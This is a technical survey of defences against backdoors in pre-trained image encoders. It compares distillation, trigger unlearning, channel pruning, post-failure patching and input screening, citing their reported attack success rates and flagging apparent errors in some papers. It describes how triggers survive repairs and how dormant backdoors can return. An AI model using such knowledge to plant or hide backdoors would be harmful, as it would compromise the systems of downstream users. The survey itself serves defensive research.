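In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for a better way to distill backdoored encoders. They took ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, backdoored them with BadEncoder or SSL-Backdoor, and distilled them using 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images). They then trained classifiers on the distilled encoders to recognize traffic signs, house numbers and STL-10 images.

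The teacher can be the suspect encoder itself or a copy that the defender has already partly repaired. Han and colleagues compared four repairs and found that the simplest, fine-tuning the encoder on the clean images, worked best. Fine-tuning provided most of the protection against BadEncoder, cutting its average success rate from 99.2% to 21.6%. Distillation then lowered the rate to 15.3% in the recommended set-up. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 68.0%, which recovered slightly to 68.8% in the student.

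The student can start as a copy of the poisoned encoder, as a network with random weights, or as a network the defender first trains on the clean images alone (called a warm-up in the study). The table shows results with the fine-tuned teacher, averaged over the three tasks.

| Student's starting point | Accuracy, BadEncoder | Attack success, BadEncoder | Accuracy, SSL-Backdoor | Attack success, SSL-Backdoor |
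|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.9% | 99.2% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Poisoned encoder | 69.5% | 27.5% | 70.7% | 9.3% |
| Random weights | 70.2% | 17.5% | 69.5% | 5.9% |
| Warm-up | 68.8% | 15.3% | 70.2% | 8.9% |

A student initialized as a copy of the poisoned encoder already contains the backdoor. The features that drive the backdoor stay mostly inactive on clean images, so training on those images does little to change them. The abstract's main result, a drop in attack success from 80.87% to 27.51%, matches this weaker initialization, not the method the study recommends.

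Han and colleagues recommend the warm-up because it did best on average across all four teachers. But random weights worked just as well with the fine-tuned teacher, averaging 69.9% accuracy and 11.7% attack success over both attacks, compared with 69.5% and 12.1% for the warm-up. The warm-up mattered more when the teacher was poor. With a teacher repaired by fine-pruning, for instance, accuracy after BadEncoder was 70.8% with a warm-up and 57.0% without one.

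The third choice is what the student should copy. The study tried six losses and prefers attention transfer, which compares where in the picture each layer responds most strongly. Attention transfer adds up a layer's feature maps *A*ᵢ, like those in Grad-CAM, into a single map:

$$Q = \sum_i |A_i|^p$$

The power *p* gives strong responses more weight. At each layer, the loss scales the teacher's and student's maps to length 1 and measures the distance between them. Suppose a teacher layer has two features and three positions, with responses (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 1). With *p* = 2, summing the squared responses at each position gives the map (10, 0, 5), which scales to (0.89, 0, 0.45). A student whose scaled map is (0.45, 0, 0.89) responds at the same two positions but with the relative strengths swapped, and the distance is 0.63. The map records where a layer responds but not which features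 respond, so the student can learn somewhat different features from the teacher's.

With the fine-tuned teacher and the warm-up, attention transfer lowered average attack success from 80.6% to 12.1% and reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. The FitNets loss, which copies the teacher's features directly, lowered attack success to 13.9% with the same drop in accuracy, so the choice between these two hardly matters. Another attention loss lowered attack success to 11.2%, but its students were only 49.2% accurate.

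Much of the remaining 12.1% may not be due to a backdoor. The study calculates attack success as Jia and colleagues do, so even a perfect classifier would have an attack success rate of 10% on STL-10. The distilled encoder's rate there was 12.2% after BadEncoder. On house numbers its rate was 28.5%, lower than the 37.5% for a clean encoder in the BadEncoder experiments.

Some attacks were harder to remove. A BadEncoder trigger of 15 by 15 pixels, which covers over a fifth of a CIFAR-10 picture, still succeeded 36.3% of the time on STL-10 after distillation. The success rate of BLTO, which uses an optimised trigger, fell only from 52.5% to 41.0%. Distillation worked better on CTRL, lowering its success rate from 44.1% to 9.7%. It also lowered the success rate of DRUPE, a tampering attack that keeps the embeddings of triggered images statistically similar to those of clean ones, from 76.7%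 to 11.4%.

Han and colleagues attribute BLTO's survival to entanglement, since a student that copies the target class's features would also copy whatever the trigger shares with them. But distillation removed CTRL's backdoor, even though its triggered images are also entangled with the target class. Another possible explanation is that BLTO's optimised trigger has some effect even on encoders that never contained the backdoor. The trigger's success rate on a clean encoder would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report it.

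### MIMIC and the search for benign knowledge

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIMIC, a distillation method designed specifically for encoders. It uses the suspect encoder as the teacher without repairing it first, and the student starts with random weights. MIMIC estimates which of the teacher's layers hold the most useful knowledge, so that the student can copy those layers more closely.

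It measures this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are a layer's output *L* and the encoder's final embedding *E*, both for a randomly chosen clean image:

$$I(E;L) = H(E) - H(E \mid L)$$

*H*(*E*) is the uncertainty about the embedding, and *H*(*E* | *L*) is the uncertainty that remains once the layer's output is known. If an embedding could take four equally likely values, the uncertainty would be 2 bits. A layer output that narrowed them down to two would leave 1 bit, so the mutual information would be 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Real embeddings are too complex to count this way, so MIMIC trains a small neural network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information.

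The estimate *m*ₗ for layer *l* then determines the layer's weight, β*ₗ* = α₀ + α₁(*m*ₗ − mean)/(standard deviation), where α₀ and α₁ are constants. With invented estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for four layers, α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5, the weights are 0.47, 0.73, 1 and 1.80, so the student has to match the last layer's attention map most closely.

Han and colleagues found that the estimates rose towards the last layer for clean images and stayed near zero for triggered ones. They conclude that benign knowledge gathers in the last layer. They also prove that mutual information with the embedding can't fall from one layer to the next, but this doesn't show that it rises. A trained encoder is deterministic, so each layer's output completely determines the embedding, and the exact mutual information is the same at every layer. The measured rise probably shows that the small network can predict the embedding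 more easily from later layers. The estimates for triggered images are low because BadEncoder gives those images nearly the same embedding, which leaves almost no uncertainty to reduce.

So the estimates may not locate benign knowledge in the sense the method's name suggests. The weights can still be useful, and attack success rose when Han and colleagues removed them. A fixed rule that favours later layers might work as well.

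The student's training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{embed}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The first loss term is the cosine distance between the teacher's and student's embeddings of a clean image. The second is the ordinary contrastive loss, which trains the student on the images themselves. These two terms make up the clone loss. The third term compares the teacher's and student's attention maps at every layer, with each layer weighted by β*ₗ*. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

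A student trained with the clone loss alone had an attack success rate of 69.0% on traffic signs. It started with random weights and was meant to train only on clean images, so this result is strong evidence against the simple form of the premise. The FitNets student in the earlier comparison also copied features directly, but BadEncoder succeeded against it only 4.6% of the time on the same task. Its teacher had already been fine-tuned, which probably explains much of the difference, although the students' starting points also differed.

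### MIMIC against seven other repairs

Han and colleagues compared MIMIC with seven methods, most of them adapted from supervised learning. They gave each method 2,000 clean images, or 4% of CIFAR-10. NAD distils a fine-tuned teacher into the poisoned encoder. ANP removes neurons that are sensitive to small adversarial changes, while MOTH and the repair based on DECREE make the encoder unlearn a recovered trigger. MEDIC, like MIMIC, copies the encoder into an untrained network. The figures are averages over six combinations of training set and task.

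| Method | Accuracy, BadEncoder | Attack success, BadEncoder | Accuracy, SSL-Backdoor | Attack success, SSL-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.3% | 97.7% | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.6% | 21.0% | 70.4% | 20.5% |
| NAD | 71.5% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 17.3% |
| ANP | 69.3% | 32.5% | 70.7% | 13.7% |
| MOTH | 59.2% | 24.6% | 63.2% | 19.3% |
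| DECREE-based repair | 68.7% | 78.1% | 65.9% | 14.7% |
| MEDIC | 65.8% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 10.6% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 9.8% |

MIMIC had the lowest attack success and the highest accuracy for both attacks. Its main advantage over MEDIC is accuracy, since both bring attack success close to that of a clean classifier. The DECREE row also shows that a recovered trigger can be good enough to reveal a BadEncoder backdoor but not to remove it.

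After a BadEncoder attack, MIMIC lowered accuracy by two to four points on every task except house numbers, where it raised accuracy by about seven points, so the average understates the loss on the other tasks.

MIMIC also worked in two harder tests. It still lowered attack success when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned, which is useful to a defender who can't check every image. In the other test, the attacker trained the encoder to make clean and triggered images look alike in terms of mutual information. This reduced the attack's success rate to 33.3% even before MIMIC was applied, and MIMIC lowered it to 11.9%.

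The exact figures call for caution for two reasons. First, NAD corresponds to one of the combinations in the 2024 comparison study, but BadEncoder's success rate on house numbers after that repair was 51.7% there and 29.8% here. The amount of clean data differed only slightly (5% and 4%), so results seem to vary a good deal between runs, and MIMIC's lead over some rivals is smaller than this gap. Second, the results for clean encoders may contain an error. These results matter because a defender often doesn't know whether an encoder has a backdoor, so the repair shouldn't damage a clean one. Han and colleagues report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% for clean encoders after MIMIC, which match the results for the BadEncoder versions to the second decimal place. Separate training runs are very unlikely to match so closely, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

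### Backdoors that clean images can carry

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested more directly when the premise holds. They distilled backdoored ImageNet classifiers using clean images. With a patch trigger, attack success was 99.11% in the teacher and 0.11% in the student. Attack success also fell below 1% for three other artificial triggers, including one that warps the picture.

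The next attack tied the backdoor to a pattern that many ordinary photographs already contain, such as a certain look in a small corner. Some clean images therefore triggered the teacher's backdoor response during distillation, and the student learned it. The attack succeeded on the student 96.2% of the time with a corner pattern and 96.7% with a pattern in the image's low frequencies.

Measurements of the networks' internal channels are consistent with this account. For the artificial triggers, the eight channels that contributed most to the target label ranked between the 1st and 22nd percentile by contribution on clean images. For the two natural patterns, the top eight channels ranked between the 42nd and 57th percentile, counting both teachers and students, so the channels that these backdoors relied on were much more involved in processing clean images.

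Changing the source of the clean images helped in only one case. The corner backdoor still succeeded at least 94% of the time when Lee and colleagues used everyday photographs from another dataset, synthetic pictures, or 50 ImageNet classes that included the target. Its success rate fell to zero when the 50 classes did not include the target. A defender who doesn't know the target can't choose images this way, and leaving out a class would also make the student worse at recognising it.

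These were supervised classifiers, and the attacker planted the backdoor by falsifying labels, so the rates don't carry over to encoders. They do show that "clean" images must be free of anything that sets off the backdoor, as well as unaltered. The near-zero rates for ordinary patches are also better than MIMIC's 69.0% with the clone loss, but the classifier students trained on far more images and partly on their true labels, which an encoder's student doesn't have.

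### The cost compared with training a new encoder

Anyone with enough trusted images could train a new encoder and ignore the suspect one, so distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher adds something those images can't supply. The experiments only partly show whether it does, because the main results don't include encoders trained on the same clean images without a teacher. The warm-up student is such an encoder before distillation begins, but the study's tables give its accuracy only after distillation.

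A distillation pass over 5% of the images takes about a twentieth as many training steps as a pass over all of them, plus one run of the teacher per image. The defender still has to train every weight in the student, which needs much more memory than training a classifier on a fixed encoder. For a small ResNet the memory needed is modest, and Han and colleagues ran their whole study on two consumer graphics cards.

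It is much less clear how much clean data the defence would need for a large encoder. Four percent of CLIP's training set would be 16 million image-text pairs, and someone who downloads CLIP doesn't get any of them. A smaller share might be enough, but these experiments don't show whether the student needs a certain proportion of the data or a certain number of images. Most of them also drew the clean images from the encoder's own training set. When *Secure Transfer Learning* tested a published distillation defence with images from either the original training set or the new task, the DRUPE attack still succeeded at least 50% of the time when encoders trained on CIFAR-10 were used to classify house numbers.

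In the more recent *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues leave the suspect encoder unchanged instead of copying it, and correct its embeddings towards those of a trusted reference. One of their experiments is also relevant to judging distilled encoders, because it shows that an attack can fail while the triggered images are still misclassified. They adjusted the embeddings of triggered images using the decoder from DeDe, which turns embeddings back into pictures. Strong adjustments reduced the attack success rate to zero, but accuracy on the triggered images never exceeded 0.20%. Saha and colleagues' distilled students, by contrast, classified images correctly nearly as often with the trigger as without it. The 2024 comparison and the MIMIC experiments report only clean accuracy and attack success, so they don't show how often their repaired encoders lead to the right class for triggered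 images.

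## Repairing the encoder in place

A defender can also keep the suspect encoder and change its weights until the trigger stops working. Fine-tuning continues the encoder's training on clean images, on the assumption that the weights behind the backdoor will lose their effect, wherever they are. Unlearning trains the encoder to ignore a pattern that imitates the attacker's trigger, so the defender needs a good imitation but doesn't need to know which weights respond to the trigger. Pruning and filtering work on channels, the separate feature maps that each layer produces. Both assume that the backdoor depends on particular channels and that the defender can identify them without the trigger.

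### Fine-tuning on a clean task

A developer with clean, labelled images can fine-tune the whole encoder on the new task instead of training a linear probe. In the MoCo-v3 test mentioned earlier, Tejankar and colleagues found that this reduced the number of triggered images classified as the target class from 1,709 to 686 out of 4,950, and raised accuracy on triggered images from 46.9% to 63.3%. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned classifier put only 18 images into the target class, so most of the remaining 686 errors come from the backdoor.

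Fine-tuning at a very high learning rate would erase more of the backdoor, but also much of what the encoder learned in its original training. Fine-tuning also ties the encoder to one task, so a team with five tasks has to store five encoders. With only a few labelled images per class, there may be too little data to fine-tune at all.

Han and colleagues repaired their teacher before distillation by fine-tuning it on unlabelled images. This method avoids tying the encoder to one task, but it lowered accuracy by about eight points.

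### Unlearning the triggers that a scan recovers

SSL-Cleanse, the cluster-by-cluster scanner, has a repair step that uses the triggers it recovers. The defender makes a copy *f*′ of the suspect encoder *f* and trains only the copy. For each clean picture, the defender makes two altered versions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and adds a recovered trigger to *x*₂ half of the time. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_1),\, f'(\hat{x}_2)\big)$$

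where *x̂*₂ is the second version, with or without the trigger. The original encoder never sees the trigger here, so it shows the copy where the picture belongs. In the earlier example with birds and trucks, the clean bird had the embedding (0.1, 0.9) and the triggered bird (0.8, 0.3). Their cosine similarity is 0.45, and training pushes it towards 1. The versions without a trigger keep the copy's ordinary embeddings in place. A picture never gets the trigger that leads to its own cluster, since a trigger that moves pictures towards ships has little to teach about a ship.

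Zheng and colleagues report that the attack success rate after repair averages 0.3% on ImageNet-100 and 1.2% on CIFAR-10. Each row below averages the results for encoders trained with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2.

| Training images | Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 42.8% | 0.9% | 83.1% | 81.9% |
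| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 73.3% | 1.6% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 33.4% | 0.3% | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 41.9% | 0.3% | 52.3% | 50.9% |

The repair also worked on other tasks. With a CIFAR-10 encoder, it lowered SSL-Backdoor's success rate from 36.6% to 1.8% on STL-10 and from 38.3% to 1.0% on traffic signs. The initial scan took about 20 minutes and used 10% of the ImageNet-100 training images, and the repair then took about seven minutes on two graphics cards.

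The repair can only start if the scan finds a trigger. On ImageNet-100, the scan flagged 239 of 300 backdoored encoders, so about one in five would go unrepaired. It also flagged 46 of 300 clean encoders, which would undergo an unnecessary repair. The tests covered only the two poisoning attacks in the table, neither of which tampers with the weights.

### Unlearning with a teacher to protect accuracy

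Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *SSLDefender*, start from DECREE's idea that triggered pictures have nearly identical embeddings. They don't look for the smallest such pattern. Instead, they train several small generator networks that turn random noise into triggers, and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max(0,\ \epsilon_i - s_i) - \eta\, I_i\Big]$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the average similarity between pictures carrying a trigger from generator *i*, and ϵᵢ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.8, a similarity of 0.6 costs 0.2, and anything above 0.8 costs nothing. *I*ᵢ estimates the mutual information between the noise and the trigger, and η is its weight. Rewarding this information should discourage a generator from producing the same pattern every time, so the defender gets a range of triggers to unlearn. (The printed formula has the opposite sign for similarity, which would push the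 embeddings apart and must be a slip.)

The unlearning step then trains the suspect encoder, now called the student, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, W(S_c, S_t) + \beta\, W(S_c, T_c)$$

*S*_c and *S*_t are the student's embeddings of clean and triggered images, and *T*_c is the embeddings of the clean images from the teacher, a fine-tuned copy of the encoder. *W* is a distance between two groups of embeddings, and α and β set the balance between the two terms. The first term removes the trigger's effect, and the second preserves ordinary performance.

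Both terms are necessary. With only the first, BadEncoder's success rate on a SimCLR encoder fell from 98.9% to 0.9%, but accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%. With only the second, the attack still succeeded 65.3% of the time. Together they gave 0.6% attack success and 81.2% accuracy.

The distance *W* compares groups of embeddings, so it can be small even if triggered pictures don't get their own embeddings back. It projects the embeddings onto lines, sorts the values along each line and compares the sorted lists. Suppose three clean pictures have the values 1, 2 and 3. If the trigger changes these to 3, 1 and 2, the sorted lists are the same and the distance is 0, although every picture has the wrong value. SSL-Cleanse's loss compares picture by picture, so it would be above 0 here. Training might not produce a student with such mismatches in practice. Testing this would require accuracy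 on triggered images, but the *SSLDefender* tables give only clean accuracy and attack success.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four repairs adapted from supervised learning. The results below are for BYOL encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The Neural Cleanse repair removes the neurons that respond most strongly to a recovered trigger.

| Repair | Accuracy, BadEncoder | Attack success, BadEncoder | Accuracy, SSL-Backdoor | Attack success, SSL-Backdoor |
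|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 99.0% | 89.4% | 30.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.2% | 13.3% | 40.6% | 9.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 59.8% | 17.6% | 49.8% | 10.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 66.4% | 14.3% | 70.3% | 8.4% |
| NAD | 60.2% | 7.2% | 53.6% | 4.3% |
| SSLDefender | 84.1% | 1.9% | 87.4% | 2.1% |

The gap in accuracy is probably exaggerated. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 33 points here after a BadEncoder attack, compared with eight in Han and colleagues' experiments. The defender in this test had only 5% of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 500 images, while Han and colleagues used 2,500. A better-tuned baseline might have lost much less. SSLDefender's results are still strong for so few images, and it lowered the success rate of a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies from 89.8% to 0.6%.

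The repair reduced accuracy more in a larger encoder. With a backdoored CLIP image encoder, attack success fell from over 99% to about 2% or less on three tasks, but accuracy fell by four to eight points.

The source of the clean images also matters, because people who download an encoder rarely have its training set. When SSLDefender repaired CIFAR-10 encoders using images of traffic signs, SSL-Backdoor's success rate fell only from 30.9% to 18.5%, while BadEncoder's was 6.6% after the repair. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 72.4% for the SSL-Backdoor encoder and from 83.2% to 73.5% for the BadEncoder one. Unlearning therefore seems to need images similar to the encoder's training data, especially when the backdoor came from poisoned data.

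The whole procedure took under three minutes on one consumer graphics card, while retraining the encoder took about 27 minutes.

### Planting a trigger in order to unlearn it

Planted-trigger unlearning (2025) does not require searching for the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with their own trigger, then trains the encoder to ignore it. This is claimed to make the encoder less sensitive to triggers in general, so that the attacker's trigger stops working too.

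The claim comes from an experiment with ten BadEncoder backdoors in one CIFAR-10 encoder. Each used a different 8 by 8 patch and targeted a different class. Unlearning any one of the real triggers greatly weakened all ten. Unlearning a trigger that SSL-Cleanse had recovered also weakened the others, though less consistently. All ten came from the same attack and used patches, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far the effect extends to other kinds of trigger.

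The full defence was tested against a wider range of attacks. The defender plants the backdoor by training the encoder to map pictures with the new trigger to the embedding of a chosen class, much as BadEncoder does. The defender then removes it by training the encoder to move the embeddings of triggered pictures back to their clean embeddings and away from that class. In both steps, another loss term keeps clean embeddings where they were.

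On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 68.87% to 9.05%, while accuracy fell by 1.74 points. The attacks were SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BadEncoder and ESTAS, another attack that controls the training. The success rate includes images from the target class, so even a perfect classifier would score 10%. BadEncoder and ESTAS were the hardest to remove, but their success rates both ended below 15%. On ImageNet-100, the average for three attacks fell from 46.10% to below 2%.

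CTRL is the most informative case because its trigger covers the whole image, whereas the planted trigger was a patch. The defence still worked, which supports the idea that its effect isn't limited to triggers that resemble the planted one.

Unlearning an arbitrary trigger is not enough to remove a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tried SSLDefender's unlearning step with three random triggers that nobody had planted, and BadEncoder's success rate fell from 99.0% to 41.4%, 51.3% and 77.4%. Unlearning a recovered trigger lowered it to 1.9%. A random patch has little effect on the embeddings, so there is little to unlearn. A planted trigger moves every image's embedding to one place, and undoing that may change the same features that the attacker's backdoor uses.

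A poor imitation of the real trigger has a similar weakness. With a DECREE pattern in place of SSLDefender's generated triggers, the same repair left BadEncoder with a success rate of 35.2%. (The accuracies in that comparison appear to mix encoders trained with SimCLR and BYOL, so only the attack success rates are useful.)

Part of the benefit could come from further training on clean images, which weakens BadEncoder on its own. But the defence became much weaker without the term that pulls triggered images back to their clean embeddings, so further training can't be the whole explanation. The tests didn't include an attacker who expected this defence and, for example, trained the backdoor to survive the unlearning of other triggers.

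### Finding channels to remove

Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) needs no images. For each channel, it computes an upper bound on how strongly the channel can amplify a change in its input. It assumes that a backdoor needs channels with a high bound, because a small trigger has to cause a large change in the output. In each layer, it removes the channels whose bound is more than *u* standard deviations above the layer's mean, where *u* is a number that the defender chooses.

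*Secure Transfer Learning* tests CLP on tampered encoders with values of *u* from 0 to 10. No value gave both high accuracy and low attack success, and the two fell almost together as CLP removed more channels. Direct measurements of how much the trigger changed each channel's output show why. Channels with a high bound tended to change more in a supervised network, but there was no clear link in an encoder backdoored by DRUPE, so CLP was removing channels more or less regardless of the backdoor.

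CLP may still be useful against some attacks. In the planted-trigger experiments, it did well against SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and ESTAS on CIFAR-10, but poorly against BadEncoder and on ImageNet-100.

### Keeping the channels that a clean task needs

*Secure Transfer Learning* proposes T-Core, which looks for trustworthy channels instead of suspicious ones. It is for a developer who has only an untrusted encoder and an untrusted labelled dataset for the new task. Both may contain the same trigger if they came from one dishonest supplier.

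The developer first needs clean images, and T-Core builds a small clean set from the seed images described earlier. Seeds must belong to the largest group of images in their class at every layer and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. This selection rule assumes most images in each class are clean. T-Core selected no poisoned seeds in 212 of 225 tests with different datasets, attacks and poison rates.

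T-Core finds the channels by damaging the encoder and then testing which channels help repair it. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the features, until the classifier does badly on the new task. It then freezes those layers and gives each channel a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Training adjusts the masks to restore accuracy on the clean set. A channel that helps recognise clean images keeps a high value, while one that mainly serves the backdoor should end up with a low one.

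T-Core applies these masks to the original, undamaged encoder. It keeps about 90% of the channels, resets the rest to random weights and trains those together with the classifier. Finding the channels to reset involves training less than 1% of the encoder's parameters, but the retraining covers nearly 10%.

*Secure Transfer Learning* compares the method with a published distillation defence when only the encoder is backdoored. In the table below, both use the same 20% of the new task's images, and each cell gives accuracy, then attack success. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

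| Attack and task | No defence | Distillation | T-Core, classifier only | T-Core, channels retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 76.6% / 98.5% | 54.5% / 3.5% | 64.5% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 0.9% |
| BadEncoder, traffic signs | 80.8% / 99.6% | 69.3% / 1.6% | 63.7% / 1.1% | 90.1% / 0.4% |
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 65.4% / 97.6% | 71.8% / 32.3% | 64.6% / 3.5% | 92.2% / 2.8% |
| DRUPE, house numbers | 73.0% / 92.7% | 72.8% / 50.1% | 74.1% / 5.2% | 92.2% / 2.8% |
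| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 75.3% / 44.9% | 62.4% / 1.7% | 50.8% / 2.5% | 62.4% / 0.7% |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-10 | 82.4% / 58.5% | 69.6% / 4.7% | 63.6% / 2.6% | 84.5% / 0.4% |

T-Core's clearest advantage over distillation is on house numbers, where distillation left a working backdoor and T-Core did not. The comparison doesn't include MIMIC, the distillation method designed for encoders.

The accuracies in the last column aren't a fair comparison, because T-Core trains part of the encoder on the new task's labels, while the distilled encoder gets only a new classifier. This extra training also explains how a repaired encoder can beat the undefended one by almost ten points on traffic signs. When T-Core removed the untrusted channels and trained only the classifier, it was often no more accurate than distillation. Retraining the channels recovers the accuracy but makes the encoder specific to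 one task, as fine-tuning does. The two house-number results in the last column are also identical (92.20% and 2.82% in both), so one may be a copying error.

CTRL caused the largest loss, about 24 points, when T-Core trained only the classifier. This may be because the backdoor and the target class are entangled. If they share features, removing the channels behind one also harms the other. The assumption that a backdoor has its own channels seems to fit tampered encoders better.

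T-Core also kept attack success below 10% when only the new task's dataset was poisoned, and when the encoder and the dataset shared a trigger.

### Patching after a reported failure

A user may discover a backdoor only when a deployed system makes a strange mistake. *Mudjacking* (2024) starts from one such misclassified input and adjusts the encoder to correct it. The input may contain the attacker's actual trigger, so the defender has evidence that isn't available in the other repairs. Correcting that one image isn't enough, because other images with the trigger will have different content.

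The method minimises a weighted sum of three loss terms, one for each of its goals. One, the locality loss, is small when the encoder gives clean, unlabelled images nearly the same embeddings before and after the patch. It plays the same role as the teacher in SSLDefender. The tests covered image and language models, five existing attacks, and thirteen attacks designed to resist the patch. *Mudjacking* reports better results than fine-tuning, classifier defences adapted to encoders, and patching only the classifier.

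The method also corrects mistakes that weren't caused by a backdoor, so a successful patch doesn't prove that there was an attack. This breadth is useful because the person reporting a failure may not know its cause. The method can't protect against the first failure, because someone has to notice it before the encoder can be patched.

### Is the backdoor gone or only dormant?

A low attack success rate shows that one trigger no longer leads to one class in one classifier. Researchers can measure this rate because they planted the backdoor. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they need other evidence that the repair worked.

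Scanning the repaired encoder again gives weak evidence that the backdoor is gone if the repair used the same scanner. SSL-Cleanse trains the encoder to ignore the patterns that its own search finds, so a second search could find nothing while the real trigger still works. A different scanner gives better evidence. In the experiment with ten backdoors, the smallest pattern that DECREE found became several times larger after the encoder unlearned one of SSL-Cleanse's triggers. A pattern as large as the one a clean encoder needs would suggest that the repair worked, at least for the kinds of backdoor that DECREE can detect.

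An encoder that passes every scan could still regain its backdoor when someone trains it further. Jin and colleagues designed dormant backdoors that do this. A repair could accidentally leave a similar backdoor if it blocks the path from the trigger to the target class but leaves the features that detect the trigger intact.

T-Core's test with the same trigger in both the encoder and the new dataset comes closest to checking whether the repaired encoder still detects the trigger. If it did, poisoned images in the new dataset could quickly link the trigger to the target class again. Attack success stayed below 10%, but T-Core also keeps suspicious images out of training, so it is unclear which part of the defence was responsible.

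A more direct test would be to train a repaired encoder and a clean one on the same data, including a few triggered images. If the repaired encoder learned the backdoor from fewer triggered images than the clean one, the repair must have left part of it behind. Repeating the comparison with only clean images would show whether ordinary fine-tuning restores the backdoor.

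## Screening images when the encoder is used

An operator who can't filter the training data or repair the encoder can still check every incoming image. If a picture of a cat carries the trigger, a backdoored encoder may give it the embedding of a banana even though it still shows a cat. Screening methods assume that a triggered image's embedding doesn't match its content, and they differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch.

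This premise holds despite entanglement, because an embedding in the middle of the banana cluster is normal for a picture of a banana but suspicious for a picture of a cat. It fails for a triggered picture of a real banana, whose embedding is roughly right. That is harmless when the encoder is in use, but it matters when filtering training images, because SSL-Backdoor and CTRL put the trigger only on pictures of the target class. Clean encoders also produce wrong embeddings for some pictures, so a mismatch between picture and embedding doesn't prove a backdoor on its own.

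### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

*DeDe* compares each picture with the one its decoder rebuilds from the embedding. If a picture of a cat has the embedding of a banana, the decoder should produce an image unlike the cat.

An embedding leaves out most details of colour, texture and position, so the decoder also gets a few small patches of the original picture. For a picture *x*, the error is

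$$\ell(x) = \big\lVert x - h_d\big(f(x),\, h_e(M \odot x)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here *f* is the suspect encoder, which stays fixed, and *M* ⊙ *x* is the picture with most of its patches hidden. The small network *h*ₑ encodes the visible patches, and *h*_d is the decoder. Training reduces the average error over a set of unlabelled pictures. The pictures can come from another dataset, or from the suspect training set if less than 1% of it is poisoned.

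DeDe hides 90% of each picture during training and 99% during screening, so that the decoder has to rely on the embedding. With 64 patches per picture, about six are visible in training and at most one in screening. A few random patches seldom contain the whole trigger, so they do little to help the decoder reproduce a triggered picture. DeDe flags a picture if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average training error. Training the decoder on 50,000 small pictures took just over 70 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

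The table gives the results for test sets in which half of the 10,000 images carried the trigger. The poisoned captions and BadCLIP are attacks on CLIP encoders. In the last two columns, the decoder's training images came from STL-10 instead of the dataset the attacker used.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Caught, STL-10 decoder | Flagged, STL-10 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
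| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Poisoned captions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 72.1% | 27.9% |

In almost every row, the two rates for each decoder add up to 100%. When half the test images carry the trigger, this happens if the detector flags exactly half the images. The threshold used for these figures therefore seems to depend on the share of triggered images, which an operator doesn't know. The results show that the errors of clean and triggered images differ, but not how well the 1.5 rule works.

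The CTRL result also depends on knowing which attack was used. For CTRL alone, *DeDe* hides only 75% of each image in training and adds the embeddings of random noise images, because the embeddings of CTRL's triggered images fell outside the usual range.

In a second test, 100 of the 10,000 images carried a trigger. Against CTRL, DeDe caught 90 of them but also flagged about 1,900 clean images, so about one in 22 flagged images carried a trigger. DeDe did better against DRUPE, catching about 98 triggered images and flagging about 310 clean ones.

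*DeDe* also describes a case where 1% of a developer's labelled CIFAR-10 data is poisoned and the developer screens both the training and the test images. Screening lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1.3% for BadEncoder, but only from 98.3% to 30.5% for BadCLIP.

### Why pixel distance is a poor measure

A rebuilt picture can show the right subject and still differ from the original in most pixels. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness values 0, 0, 10 and 10 has a squared distance of 400 from its mirror image, but only 100 from a uniform grey row of fives. Self-supervised training often flips pictures at random, so an embedding may not record which way a dog faces. A decoder that draws the dog facing the wrong way could then score worse than one that draws a grey blur.

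In DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues also argue that distance carries little information in large pictures, because random differences all have nearly the same length. The length of a vector of *d* independent standard normal numbers, divided by √*d*, approaches 1 as *d* grows. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are not independent, so this argument applies only loosely.

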